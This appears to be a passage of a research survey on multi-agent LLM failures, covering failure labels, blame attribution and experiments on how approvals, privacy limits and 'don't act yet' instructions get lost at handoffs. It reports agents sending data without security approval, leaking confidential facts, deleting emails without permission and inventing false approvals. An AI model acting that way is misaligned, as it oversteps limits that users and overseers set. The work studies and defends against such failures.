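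These groups followed a simple protocol that set who saw which answers and when the discussion ended. A different rule, such as requiring the group to check the evidence before finishing, might have prevented some of the wrong answers. A better model that was less ready to agree might have done the same. The label "premature consensus" can therefore describe a fault in either the protocol or the model.

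### From a label to a repair

In the kettle refund, the gap was in the schema, which isn't one of the agents in the trace. A reader using MAST could correctly say either that the support agent withheld information or that the payments agent failed to ask for clarification. A developer might then rewrite one of the agents' prompts instead of the schema.

Failure labels reliably show where trouble became visible, which tells developers where to look. A failure mode that keeps appearing at the same handoff is a good reason to examine that handoff. But the labels don't show what would have happened if the system had been arranged differently.

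A failure label can be frequent without being important. Cemri and colleagues found some of their failure modes in successful runs too. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the MAST labels to runs of other agents and compared successes with failures. With the model Gemini 3 Flash, agents repeated steps in 71% of the failed runs, but also in 59% of the successful ones. Repeating steps is the most common mode in MAST, and it may often be a normal part of searching for an answer. Incorrect verification distinguished failures from successes much better, appearing in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. Even so, it could be a symptom of failure rather than a cause, since harder problems are also harder to check.

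Cemri and colleagues tested possible fixes by changing two of the frameworks and running them again. In ChatDev, they first rewrote the role prompts so that only the senior agent in a conversation could end it. They then changed the structure instead, so that work returned for further review until the agent playing the chief technology officer was satisfied. On a set of 32 small programming projects, ChatDev succeeded on 8 (25.0%) with the original design, 11 (34.4%) with the new prompts and 13 (40.6%) with the new structure. With so few projects, a few lucky runs could account for much of the gain. On HumanEval, a standard programming test, ChatDev's score rose from 89.6% to 90.3% with the new prompts and 91.5% with the new structure.

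In the other trial, agents built with the AG2 framework solved mathematics problems together. With GPT-4, a better prompt raised accuracy from 84.75% to 89.75%, while a new structure with separate agents for solving, coding and verifying raised it only to 85.5%. With GPT-4o, each change raised accuracy from 84.25% to about 89%. The benefit of the new structure thus depended on the model, just as the strict schema described earlier helped weak agents far more than strong ones.

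Because the models stayed the same, the trials are fairly good evidence that the arrangement of a system can cause failures. But the trials changed several things at once. The improved prompt for the mathematics agents, for example, also told them to verify their answers, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better communication and how much from more checking.

Pitre and colleagues compared set-ups that answered the same questions and differed in one respect. Letting agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require several facts. Neither going from three agents to seven nor adding a hierarchy significantly changed the failure rate, and explicit roles had no detectable effect. This suggests that giving agents job titles achieves little on its own. It is consistent with the ChatDev result, because the new prompts there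 changed who was allowed to end a conversation. Experiments on responsibility in teams test the effect of roles more directly.

Most of the failed discussions had labels for poor consensus and poor recovery, but giving the agents better evidence through retrieval helped most. This result supports Pitre and colleagues' advice against treating their labels as causal explanations.

### Naming an agent and a step

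Reading traces is slow, so researchers have built programs that diagnose failed runs automatically. Nearly all of them try to identify which agent was responsible and at which step the decisive error occurred. Who&When, a widely used benchmark for these programs, defines an error as decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If a run has several such errors, the benchmark uses the earliest.

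For the refund, this definition oddly identifies the support agent's message as the earliest step that could have prevented the failure, even though the message complied with the schema. If the support agent had sent 50 instead of 5000, the payments agent would have paid the correct 50 dollars. A program that must name an agent as the cause will therefore probably name the support agent.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a different definition. They look for the point at which failure became inevitable, and take account of each agent's job. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to verify facts, lets it through. Under Who&When's definition, the first agent is at fault, but Chen and colleagues blame the verifier. Two analysts could therefore agree on what happened in a run and still blame different agents.

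The TraceElephant benchmark contains 220 failed runs and records both what each agent received and what it produced. Who&When records only the output, and Chen and colleagues judge that developers can't reliably attribute at least 21% of its 184 failures from output alone. This is a serious gap for studying handoffs, because what one agent hands over is part of the next agent's input. Experts who labelled TraceElephant independently had agreement scores of 0.72 on which agent caused the failure and 0.64 on which step did, where 1 is perfect agreement. Given complete traces and the correct answer to the task, the best method that didn't rerun anything identified the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, its accuracy on steps fell to about 17%.

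TraceElephant also includes the agents' prompts and the system's design, so a reader might notice a missing rule. But each failure still has to be attributed to a component and a step. If the true cause is a rule missing from the specification, every available answer is wrong, and a more accurate program would only match the experts' choice of agent more often.

*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) examines handoffs more directly. Its program first estimates which earlier steps each step relied on, then checks, for up to two of these connections per step, how the later step used the information from the earlier one. A model then reads the whole trace with these findings and chooses the decisive step. In one example, code correctly finds that the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart are Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ends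 up in the final answer. A program that only traced the information back would lead to the code, which was correct, whereas BLADE also examines how the next agent used the code's output.

BLADE found the right step in an average of 57.6% of cases across 1,228 failed runs from five sets, compared with 52.0% for a model that simply read the whole trace. Adding the handoff findings to a map of which step relied on which raised accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on the four sets where Guo and colleagues tested this. The findings were most informative where researchers had planted the errors. In one such set, a step with a suspicious handoff was the decisive one in 59.5% of cases, compared with 11.9% in naturally occurring failures.

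BLADE borrows the idea of blame from Findler and Felleisen's software contracts, but its contracts are implicit. It checks whether the receiver understood its source and met the requirements of the task, including using the right unit, so it might detect that something was wrong with the refund. It would then have to assign the connection one of nine labels, such as faithful use, misinterpretation, unverified adoption and propagation of an earlier error. All nine describe what the receiver did with the information, and none means that the message left out something the receiver needed. Dimoulas and colleagues allowed blame to be assigned to the contract itself, whereas BLADE again attributes the failure to one agent and one step.

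Elina (2026), in *Maat*, contrasts attribution, which looks for the origin of a failure afterwards, with a program that checks each handoff against a written contract before the next agent acts on it. In a demonstration, a pricing agent passes on a 40% discount when the contract allows 10%, and the program, also called Maat, blocks the message even though it is well formed. In 522 simulated trials of six business workflows, Maat stopped 94 runs. Elina reviewed all 94 by hand and found 35 false alarms, which came from defects in Maat and not from the agents.

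## Experiments on restrictions lost at a handoff

Two experiments from August 2026 kept the task fixed and changed the text one agent passed to the next, rather than only labelling finished runs. Both concerned restrictions such as "don't send this until security has approved it", and neither involved an attacker.

### A missing approval becomes a formality

In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave language models invented office tasks, such as exporting customer data, changing an audit log or sharing a document outside the company. Each task contained a blocker, an unmet requirement that rules out certain actions until somebody meets it.

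In each run, a reviewer with access to the company's policy identifies the blocker, a model then writes a handoff, and an executor reads the handoff and chooses from a fixed list of actions. The executor can't see the full policy or find out whether an approval exists. Its instructions are to treat the handoff as authoritative, to choose a safe alternative if the handoff states a blocker or a duty to check for approval, and to carry on if the handoff contains only a caveat. The reviewer had found the blocker in all 1,296 runs of the main experiment, so later failures can't be due to the reviewer missing it.

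Sun and colleagues represent a blocker as a record with four fields:

$$z = (s, q, o, f)$$

In one of their examples, an agent has to send a redacted vendor summary outside the company before a deadline. The record for it would look roughly like this:

| Field | What it states | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Stop status, $s$ | whether the action has to wait | do not send yet |
| Prerequisite, $q$ | what is missing | approval from the security review |
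| Authority, $o$ | who can supply it | the security reviewers |
| Fallback, $f$ | what the agent may do meanwhile | request the approval |

The reviewer correctly reports that the summary contains non-public controls and that the approval is missing, marks this as a blocker, and proposes requesting the approval. But the handoff describes the approval as "a formality that will be completed after" and instructs the executor to send the summary. The executor acknowledges that the approval is missing but requests the send anyway, and nobody ever grants the approval.

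Sun and colleagues call the first property semantic availability (the information is still there) and the one that went missing operational preservation (the information still limits what the next agent may do). The idea builds on a position paper by Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, which uses "constraint drift" for a safety constraint's "loss of operational force" over the course of a run. Sun and colleagues narrow this to a single handoff and measure it in four ways:

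- Preservation, $P$: the handoff still makes the action conditional on resolving the blocker.
- Deactivation, $D$: the handoff has turned the blocker into a caveat, postponed it, or dropped it or a part the executor needs.
- Completeness, $C$: all four fields can be recovered from the handoff.
- Forbidden action, $Y$: the executor chose something the original policy rules out.

A program scored $P$ and $D$ using the writing model's status judgments and a keyword search of the text. As a check, five other models judged 240 handoffs without knowing which condition each came from. Their majority judgment matched the program's in 93% of cases on whether the blocker was still in force, but in only 65% on whether the handoff identified who could lift it.

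### What each kind of handoff lost

The conditions differ in what the writing model does with the blocker. In ownership deferral, the model leaves the unresolved approval to whoever comes next, so a duty with a named owner becomes a check that the executor might not make. In plan assimilation, it presents the plan first and the blocker as an adjustment to it. In precedent substitution, it cites a similar past case as though that case's approval carried over. In multihop compression, the blocker passes through a series of increasingly short summaries, while schema-preserving compression shortens the text but keeps the fields.

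| Handoff | Blockers deactivated | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|
| Blocker passed on unchanged | 0% | 0% |
| Ownership deferral | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Multihop compression | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Repeated "low risk" framing | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Plan assimilation | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Precedent substitution | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Schema-preserving compression | 27.8% | 0% |

Multihop compression damaged more handoffs than ownership deferral but led to about half as many forbidden actions. This may be because almost half of the compressed handoffs still contained the fallback, which gave the executor something safe to do. With schema-preserving compression, the executor never took a forbidden action. The stop status was missing or weakened in only 9.7% of those handoffs, so some of the 27.8% counted as damaged had milder damage.

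These rates don't measure how often agents lose restrictions in ordinary work, because most of the conditions push the writer to soften the blocker. The name "multihop" is also somewhat misleading, because a single model response produced the entire chain of summaries. (The later discussion of handing over unfinished work covers experiments with real chains.) In a separate comparison with 48 runs per condition, a light summary deactivated 25% of blockers and led to no forbidden actions, but a two-stage summary deactivated all of them and led to forbidden actions in 54.2% of runs.

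The rate of forbidden actions also varied widely by model. Across all conditions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in thinking mode took forbidden actions in 58.3% of runs. GPT-5.4-mini took none, although 22.7% of its handoffs had deactivated the blocker.

### Two repairs for the same handoffs

Sun and colleagues then gave each of 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, to two executor set-ups, for 128 runs per condition. Without repair, the executor took the forbidden action in 85.2% of runs.

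One repair restored all four fields to the handoff. Forbidden actions fell to 0%, and the share of runs in which the executor recognised the blocker rose from 6.2% to 99.2%. The other repair told the executor to check for visible authorization before acting. Forbidden actions fell to 1.6%, and to 0% with a stricter version of the instruction. But 95.3% of the handoffs were still deactivated, because this repair did not change them.

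A further test, with freshly written handoffs, restored one field at a time:

| Restored to the handoff | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.2% |
| Prerequisite only | 73.4% |
| Authority only | 21.9% |
| Fallback only | 10.9% |
| Stop status only | 0% |
| All four fields | 0% |

Telling the executor what was missing hardly helped, but telling it to stop was enough, even when the handoff didn't fully explain why. This is the clearest measurement of the difference between mentioning a restriction and keeping it in force. However, when Sun and colleagues restored the fallback, they also replaced the handoff's recommended action, so the executor no longer received a recommendation to go ahead.

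### Whom to blame when either repair works

Changing either the handoff or the executor prevents nearly all of the forbidden actions, so both are necessary causes. These results therefore don't settle which was at fault if we judge only by the executor's action. Similarly, the loose schema and the weaker agents were both necessary causes of most of the failed refund requests in the earlier invented example.

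Sun and colleagues told the executor to trust the handoff and to treat caveats as non-blocking, so it would be harsh to blame an executor that read "a formality" and sent the summary. The failure is a specification fault, because the protocol combined the rule that the executor must trust the handoff with no requirement that the handoff keep a blocker's stop status. The writer could therefore shorten and rephrase the text without breaking any rule. If the protocol had required the writer to copy that status unchanged unless somebody granted approval, the same softened text would be the writer's fault.

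The instruction also inflates the number of forbidden actions. An executor in a real system might be more suspicious. When the prompt asked for a check, executors given the same handoffs recognised the blocker in 77.3% of runs. So I expect the damage to the handoff text to carry over to other systems better than the 85.2% figure does.

The handoff is worth repairing even when the executor's check works, because the check protects only one decision by one agent. If another agent later retrieves the same handoff from shared memory and hasn't been told to check, it will read that the approval is a formality. A developer who tests only the final action would see a failure rate of 1.6% and might well leave the handoff as it is.

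### Facts survive better than the limits on their use

The other experiment, in *Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), concerns privacy and uses 36 scenarios in areas such as scheduling, human resources and medical administration. In a typical scenario, someone can't attend a meeting because of an appointment with an immigration lawyer. The coordinator needs to know that the person is unavailable but must not learn why. Models wrote a handoff from each conversation in five formats: free prose, shorter prose, prose with an instruction to keep restrictions, a template with separate sections, and a structured record. Further tests limited the handoff to 40 or 25 words.

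A judge model scored how well each fact and each restriction survived: 1 if the handoff preserved it, 0.75 if it paraphrased it, 0.35 if it weakened it and 0 if it left it out. The averages were:

| Model | Restrictions, no hard limit | Facts, no hard limit | Restrictions, 25 words | Facts, 25 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.954 | 0.994 | 0.690 | 0.997 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.880 | 0.980 | 0.580 | 0.972 |
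| Qwen3-32B | 0.915 | 0.986 | 0.557 | 0.977 |

A flagship model did no better at 25 words, scoring 0.526 for restrictions and 0.983 for facts. At that length, the three models in the table omitted between 25% and 39% of the restrictions and none of the facts, and they seldom weakened a restriction. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, writers who had to accommodate a deadline or a consensus often kept the topic but softened the requirement. Shortage of space and pressure to finish may therefore damage a handoff in different ways, and a search for missing keywords would catch only the omissions.

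Some restrictions were lost much more often than others. At 25 words, GPT-5-mini scored 0.806 on limits to who may hear something, but 0.285 on statements of ownership such as "Alex told me this privately". DeepSeek scored 0.075 on statements of ownership. These statements might look dispensable because they imply a limit without giving an order, but Wang and colleagues didn't find a general explanation for the losses. Relabelling the restrictions from "context" to "instructions" hardly changed their survival.

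The conversations in this test averaged about 30 words, and without a hard limit the handoffs were usually longer than the conversations they summarised. The high scores in the left half of the table are therefore weak evidence about real compression. A second test used 493 scenarios that other researchers had written for a privacy benchmark, with records of an agent's tool calls. Facts again scored at least 0.95, but restrictions scored 0.79 in the sectioned template, 0.73 in the structured record, 0.47 in free prose and 0.28 in short prose. This is better evidence that the pattern is real and that reserving a place for restrictions helps, although these scenarios are also partly synthetic.

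Handoffs can lose facts as well as restrictions. In *Governance at the Boundary*, Li and Wang (2026) tested agents on customer checks at a bank, where an early finding determines what a later agent must do. For example, a customer may share a name with a politician under special scrutiny but have a different date of birth and nationality. If a summary omits those differences, the deciding agent escalates a harmless case. On tasks where the finding had to cross two handoffs, a coordinator with subagents running on Qwen2.5-32B lost it in 22 of 26 cases, compared with 1 of 18 for gpt-4.1-mini. Both models handled almost none of the cases fully correctly, so the exact rates may not mean much. But a fact that matters only because of a rule may be as easy to lose as the rule itself, since it can look unimportant when the summary is written without regard to the rule.

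### "Use discretion" and "do not disclose"

Wang and colleagues also tested how the wording of a restriction that survives the handoff affects leaks. They gave an agent handoffs that always contained the sensitive fact, varied only the sentence about disclosure, and counted how often the fact appeared in the agent's output. Each cell gives the number of leaks out of 48.

| Wording in the handoff | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
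|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 44 | 38 | 35 |
| "Use discretion" | 35 | 24 | 18 |
| "Please consider not disclosing" | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| "X is confidential" | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| "Do not disclose X" | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The large drop in leaks comes between "use discretion" and "please consider not disclosing". Both are mild, but only the second phrase names something the agent should not do. The counts cover only listed phrases and their variants. A judge model that also counted paraphrases found more leaks, for example 44 instead of 35 for GPT-5-mini with "use discretion", but the drop came between the same two phrases.

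Shortening "do not disclose the appointment" to "use discretion" therefore removes most of the protection, even though the handoff still mentions privacy. The next agent is unlikely to add the restriction back. When Wang and colleagues had models write handoffs from material with no stated restriction, only 3 of the 40 handoffs included one.

### Typed fields as a remedy

An obvious remedy is to give restrictions a field of their own. Wang and colleagues tried a record in which every fact has a list of permitted audiences, and told the agent to mention a fact only to an audience on its list. A record for the lawyer's appointment could look like this:

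```json
{"facts": [
  {"text": "Dana is unavailable on Thursday at 2 pm",
   "allowed_audiences": ["coordinator"]},
  {"text": "Dana is seeing an immigration lawyer",
   "allowed_audiences": []}]}
```

With correct lists, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek each leaked nothing in 48 runs. When the researchers reversed the meaning of the lists, GPT-5-mini leaked in 44 of 48 runs, about as often as with no restriction. Misspelling the field's name led to 23 leaks. A validator could catch the misspelling if the schema required the field, but a reversed list is still valid, just as 5000 was a valid number in the refund message.

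The result of zero leaks is a best case, because the researchers filled in the lists from their own answer key. With errors in 5% of the entries, the two models leaked 2 and 3 times in 48 runs, and with errors in 30% they leaked 11 and 15 times. When models wrote the structured records themselves, the format did little to prevent leaks. GPT-5-mini leaked in 11 of 48 runs with a record designed for privacy and in 8 of 48 with free prose.

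The typed list also did no better than a clear sentence. In the test with corrupted lists, the three models leaked 0, 1 and 1 times with an explicit written restriction, and 0, 1 and 4 times with the correct list. The reason to use a typed field is that software can check that it is present and enforce it without relying on a model to interpret it.

In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested such enforcement on tasks like granting computer access, where a decision must satisfy two requirements. With the small model Qwen3-8B and no attacker, the final decision broke a requirement in 62.5% of runs with prose handoffs and 56.2% with structured ones. In another design, the agent that read the request copied each requirement word for word and added a condition that a program could evaluate. The program then checked the final decision and blocked it if one attempt at correction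 failed. With this design, the violation rate fell to 14.6%.

Checking the structured handoffs left the share of correct decisions unchanged at 43.8%, because the system mostly replaced bad decisions with refusals to act. Violations disappeared when the researchers supplied the requirements themselves, so the violations that remained despite checking came from requirements the model had extracted incorrectly. Two other models broke requirements in only 2.8% and 8.3% of runs with unchecked structured handoffs, and did slightly worse with checked ones. The benefit of a typed field thus depends on how often the model would make mistakes without it and whether the model can fill it in correctly.

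Models can also invent restrictions or permissions when writing a handoff. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) examined summaries that agents wrote for their own later use. Between 1.2% and 2.4% of the summaries contained an invented restriction, and between 0.1% and 1.3% contained a false approval, such as a withdrawn approval presented as valid. Replacing the false approvals with neutral text cut unauthorized actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs.

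Many of the invented restrictions came from an ambiguous rule in the instructions, "Some actions need approval," which didn't specify the actions. Chu replaced the rule with a sentence explaining where requirements come from, keeping the same models on both sides of the handoff. The share of summaries with an invented restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3% on new tasks.

### Does the loss need a second agent?

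Wang and colleagues included a control without a handoff, in which a single agent read the original conversation, including the restriction. GPT-5-mini leaked in 20 of 48 runs and DeepSeek in 11. With a handoff that contained an explicit restriction, GPT-5-mini leaked in only 2 runs and DeepSeek in 1. A good handoff can evidently protect information better than the original conversation does, at least for models that overlook a restriction among other material. The comparison isn't quite fair to the single agent, since the researchers had written a clear restriction into the handoffs. A flagship model that read the original conversations leaked in only 1 of 48 runs.

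Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MasDrift*, found the opposite for actions. In their 600 tasks, the user asks for preparatory work but reserves certain steps for their own approval. For example, an agent is allowed to draft a referral letter but not to fax it, although it has a tool for faxing. A single agent took an unauthorized action in at most 1% of tasks. When supervisors passed assignments down to workers, the share was 2.7% with one level of hierarchy and 19.8% with three. Networks of equal agents stayed below 1% even though they also handed work to each other, so a handoff alone doesn't explain the increase. The deeper hierarchies also had more agents and more handoffs, so it's hard to say whether the depth, the number of agents or the number of handoffs caused the increase.

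Xu and colleagues compared two defences. One checked every pending action against the user's original request. It reduced unauthorized actions in all six model configurations and lowered task completion by 1.6 percentage points overall. The other passed a policy down the chain that each agent could only narrow. It blocked up to 54.5% of the required actions and lowered task completion by up to 36.3 points. So when the original request is available, it seems better to consult it than to rely on a copy that has passed through several agents. When the agents belong to different companies, the request may not be available, because A2A doesn't require the caller to pass it on. The quality of the handoff then matters more.

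An agent can also lose a restriction in a handoff to itself, when it runs out of context and continues from a summary it wrote. In a test from *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a user asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and added "Don't act until I tell you to." Before the summary, the agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction. Repeating the instruction in the next message only reduced the number to 13. In one session the summary had also recast the task as deleting promotional emails, a description that conflicts with the repeated instruction.

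Nearly all of these tasks are invented, but *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 44 coding sessions with real users. Salle and colleagues used language models to extract 269 instructions and check whether the next summary kept each one. The summaries dropped 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. They point out that an agent can recover much of what it was building by rereading its files, whereas an instruction not to touch something often exists only in the conversation.

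## Experiments on handing over unfinished work

In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the reviewer had always found the blocker before anyone wrote a handoff, so any information lost was something the system had already worked out. Unfinished work is harder to study. An agent that stops halfway through debugging may leave the cause out of its notes because it forgot to mention it or because it hasn't found it yet. On a real task, an evaluator usually can't tell which happened, because the notes can look the same either way and nobody knows exactly what the agent had understood.

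*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) avoids this problem by using 56 small invented worlds whose rules the experimenter knows but the agent doesn't.

### A world with two dials

Each world is a text program whose goal the agent can learn only by playing. The agent reads a screen, replies with up to five short actions and reads the result. It repeats this until it reaches the goal, runs out of moves or triggers a rule that ends the game. Liu calls each attempt a life. A row of five marks shows the agent's progress, and its score is the highest mark it reaches.

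In one world, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show the required dial settings by being off, dim, bright or blinking. One button starts a timed operation. The other completes it, but only if the dials are set correctly and the agent has made one further move in between. If three moves pass without a correct completion, the agent's life ends. Four completions win the game. An agent that doesn't know these rules sees the lamps change and its life end, and has to work out which of its actions was responsible.

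Each world has a designer's note that states its rules in at most 300 characters. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the weakest model in the study, reached the goal in 95.8% of lives with this note and 0.6% without it. Liu included only worlds that passed a test of this kind. A low score therefore mostly reflects missing knowledge rather than poor play, and 300 characters are enough to state the rules. The layout and starting values change from one life to the next, so memorising a route doesn't help a successor.

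### Separating the losses

Liu compared one agent that plays eight lives and remembers all of them with a chain of eight agents that play one life each. In the basic chain, an agent inherits a 300-character note, plays, and writes a new note for its successor. Two further chains change one thing at a time:

| Condition | What the next life starts with | What the writer of the note could read |
|---|---|---|
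| Relay ($R$) | a 300-character note | the previous note and one life |
| Compaction relay ($C$) | a 300-character note | the previous note and the records of all lives so far |
| Record relay ($F$) | the records of all earlier lives | nobody writes a note |
| Memory ($M$) | the same agent's full history | nobody writes a note |

The records contain the screens and actions but not the agent's reasoning. If each letter stands for the average score in lives five to eight, the loss in the basic chain splits into three parts:

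$$M - R = (M - F) + (F - C) + (C - R)$$

$M - F$ is the cost of changing the agent, $F - C$ the cost of compressing the records once, and $C - R$ the cost of compressing repeatedly, so that each summary builds on the last one. Liu also had agents play single lives with no information and with the designer's note, which gives the two ends of the scale:

| Model | No information | Relay | Memory | Designer's note | Share of learning lost |
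|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 | 19% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 | 48% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 | 39% |

The last column compares the loss in the relay with what the model gained from remembering its own history. All six models did worse in the relay. By its eighth life, a chain had typically got about as far as a single agent gets in four lives. In the two worst cases, it had got about as far as a single agent gets in two and a half to three.

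GPT-6 Luna's chain scored 2.75 marks below what the model achieved with the designer's note. The handoffs account for only 0.26 of those marks. The other 2.49 are for things GPT-6 Luna didn't work out even in the memory condition, when it had its whole history in front of it. Without that condition, the whole gap could be mistaken for an effect of the handoffs.

### Summaries of summaries

Liu ran all the chains for three models, each on the ten worlds where that model had lost most:

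| Model | Changing the agent | Compressing once | Compressing repeatedly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

A new agent that could read the complete records did about as well as the original agent, and slightly better with GPT-6 Astra. For the two stronger models, most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one. When the writer could read the full record, notes of the same length recovered 82% of the loss for GPT-6 Astra and 70% for GPT-6.1 Sol, but only 40% for GPT-5.6 Terra, which was also worse at summarising a full record.

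These percentages are probably somewhat too high. Liu picked the worlds because the original chains had done badly there, and some of those chains will have been unlucky, so new runs would tend to score better whatever the writer could read. Across all 56 worlds, where this problem doesn't arise, GPT-6.1 Sol recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks lost, or 61%.

This may be because each note preserved most of the correct conclusions in the previous one but added few new ones. Liu had a model check the notes against a list of each world's facts. GPT-6.1 Sol's relay notes stated 30% of the facts correctly after the first life and 50% by the fifth, then stopped improving. If one note had a fact right, the next note kept it 89% of the time. If a fact was missing, it appeared in the next note only 14% of the time.

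Suppose an agent in the world with the dials notices that a lamp was dim just before everything stopped. This means little on its own, so the agent leaves it out of a short note. The next agent sees the lamp blinking in the same position. Someone who could compare the two observations might realise that the lamp shows a dial setting, but the first observation has been lost.

This explanation fits the pattern across worlds. GPT-6.1 Sol lost almost nothing (0.03 marks) in worlds it could solve within two lives when it kept its memory, but lost 1.01 marks in worlds it needed more than four lives to solve or never solved. The weaker models lost most in worlds the two strongest found easy, and lost little in some of the hardest, where they had hardly anything to pass on. Stronger models therefore still lose marks, but in harder worlds, although the two strongest lost the smallest shares on this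 fixed set of worlds.

### A ledger didn't help, but more room did

Liu tried several different instructions with GPT-6.1 Sol on its ten worst worlds, where the ordinary relay scored 1.65, but none solved the problem. Asking the writer to revise the inherited note instead of starting afresh raised the score to 1.98. Asking for a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open gave 1.57. With 600 characters, the ledger scored 1.95, against 2.48 for the plain request.

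A longer note helped far more. With 1,500 characters, the ordinary relay scored 3.83, compared with 3.47 for 300-character notes written from the full record and 4.24 for the agent with its own memory. Doubling the limit to 3,000 brought no further gain. Liu concludes that the limit isn't the main constraint, since a writer with the record can do well within 300 characters. That seems right for such a writer, but the limit clearly matters for a writer without the record, because a longer note has room for observations that nobody has yet explained. In these worlds, a few extra lines could hold many of the useful ones. A week of work on a large program produces far more material, so a longer note would probably capture a smaller share of it.

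Liu doesn't claim that the loss would be the same size in real work. Liu also hasn't released the code, so other researchers can't yet rerun the same worlds.

### Taking over half-finished code

Experimenters can hold unfinished work fixed and vary what accompanies it, even in real programming tasks, which don't come with a list of everything an agent should have learned. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) did this with 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs in which tests decide whether a repair works. An agent running on the model Qwen started each task, and the researchers stopped it at up to three points: after its first change to the source code, after the first test result that followed, and after its first change in response to a failed test. This gave 181 unfinished repositories.

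A successor agent then took over each repository with one of four sets of material: the files alone, or the files plus a raw trace of everything the first agent had done, free-form notes, or structured notes. Software filled in some fields of the structured notes, such as the changed files and the latest test command, and a model filled in others, such as the remaining uncertainty. All successors had instructions to check the handoff against the repository and not to assume it was true. Sun and colleagues gave their executor roughly the opposite instruction.

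Each cell gives the share of tasks solved and the median number of events (actions by the model and results from its tools):

| Handoff | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository only | 46.4%, 99 | 42.5%, 49 | 34.3%, 175 |
| Raw trace | 52.5%, 41 | 49.2%, 21 | 49.2%, 73 |
| Free notes | 51.4%, 53 | 44.2%, 33 | 43.6%, 123 |
| Structured notes | 50.8%, 55 | 43.6%, 39 | 44.8%, 125 |

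The clearest effect is on the successor's effort. Any account of the earlier work cut the number of events by 20% to 59% and the text the successor had to process by 42% to 63%, although these figures exclude the work of writing the account. Without an account, a successor reruns tests and works out again why somebody changed a file. KC and Budathoki call this extra effort handoff debt.

The effect on success was smaller. Raw traces raised the solve rate for all three successors, but notes did so reliably only for Devstral. In 61 of the 181 repositories, the first agent had already fixed the bug, and the successor only had to leave it fixed. With free notes, Devstral solved a net 17 more tasks than with the repository alone, but 13 of those came from not undoing a finished fix. On the 110 repositories that still needed completing in the ordinary way, its success rate rose from 13.6% to only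 16.4% with notes, compared with 24.5% with the raw trace.

Structured notes were no better overall than free-form notes. In one task, the structured notes identified the bug and the relevant test, and the successor solved the task when all the others failed. In another, they left it unclear whether the tests had passed, and the successor failed where those with free-form notes or the raw trace succeeded. Each result came from a single run, so luck may have played a part, but the second shows that notes can include a field and still lack the information the next agent needs from it.

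### Changing models halfway

The successor models in KC and Budathoki's study were all fairly small. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a user switches between a cheap model and an expensive one mid-task. They used all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and two pairs of models: Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. The edited files always stayed in place, and the receiving model also got the full trace of the earlier work, a summary of it, or neither.

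The table below gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task. The figures for a model working alone differ between directions because Ganz and colleagues counted only tasks that lasted until the switch.

| | Claude, weak to strong | GPT, weak to strong | Claude, strong to weak | GPT, strong to weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model alone | 60.7%, $0.40 | 58.7%, $0.06 | 54.6%, $0.41 | 63.6%, $0.05 |
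| Stronger model alone | 79.2%, $0.72 | 83.7%, $0.47 | 75.8%, $0.85 | 85.8%, $0.47 |
| Full trace | 69.2%, $1.61 | 67.5%, $0.36 | 65.6%, $0.51 | 81.0%, $0.41 |
| Summary by outgoing model | 71.8%, $0.75 | 68.8%, $0.27 | 66.8%, $0.52 | 79.8%, $0.43 |
| Edited files only | 72.4%, $0.81 | 79.7%, $0.50 | 60.9%, $0.59 | 75.4%, $0.43 |

A strong model that took over from a weak one did worst with the full trace and best with neither a trace nor a summary. However, when a weak model took over from a strong one, it solved fewer tasks without the trace and took 1.6 to 2 times as many steps after the switch as it did with a summary. In all four columns, the differences between the full trace and no trace are larger than chance would easily explain.

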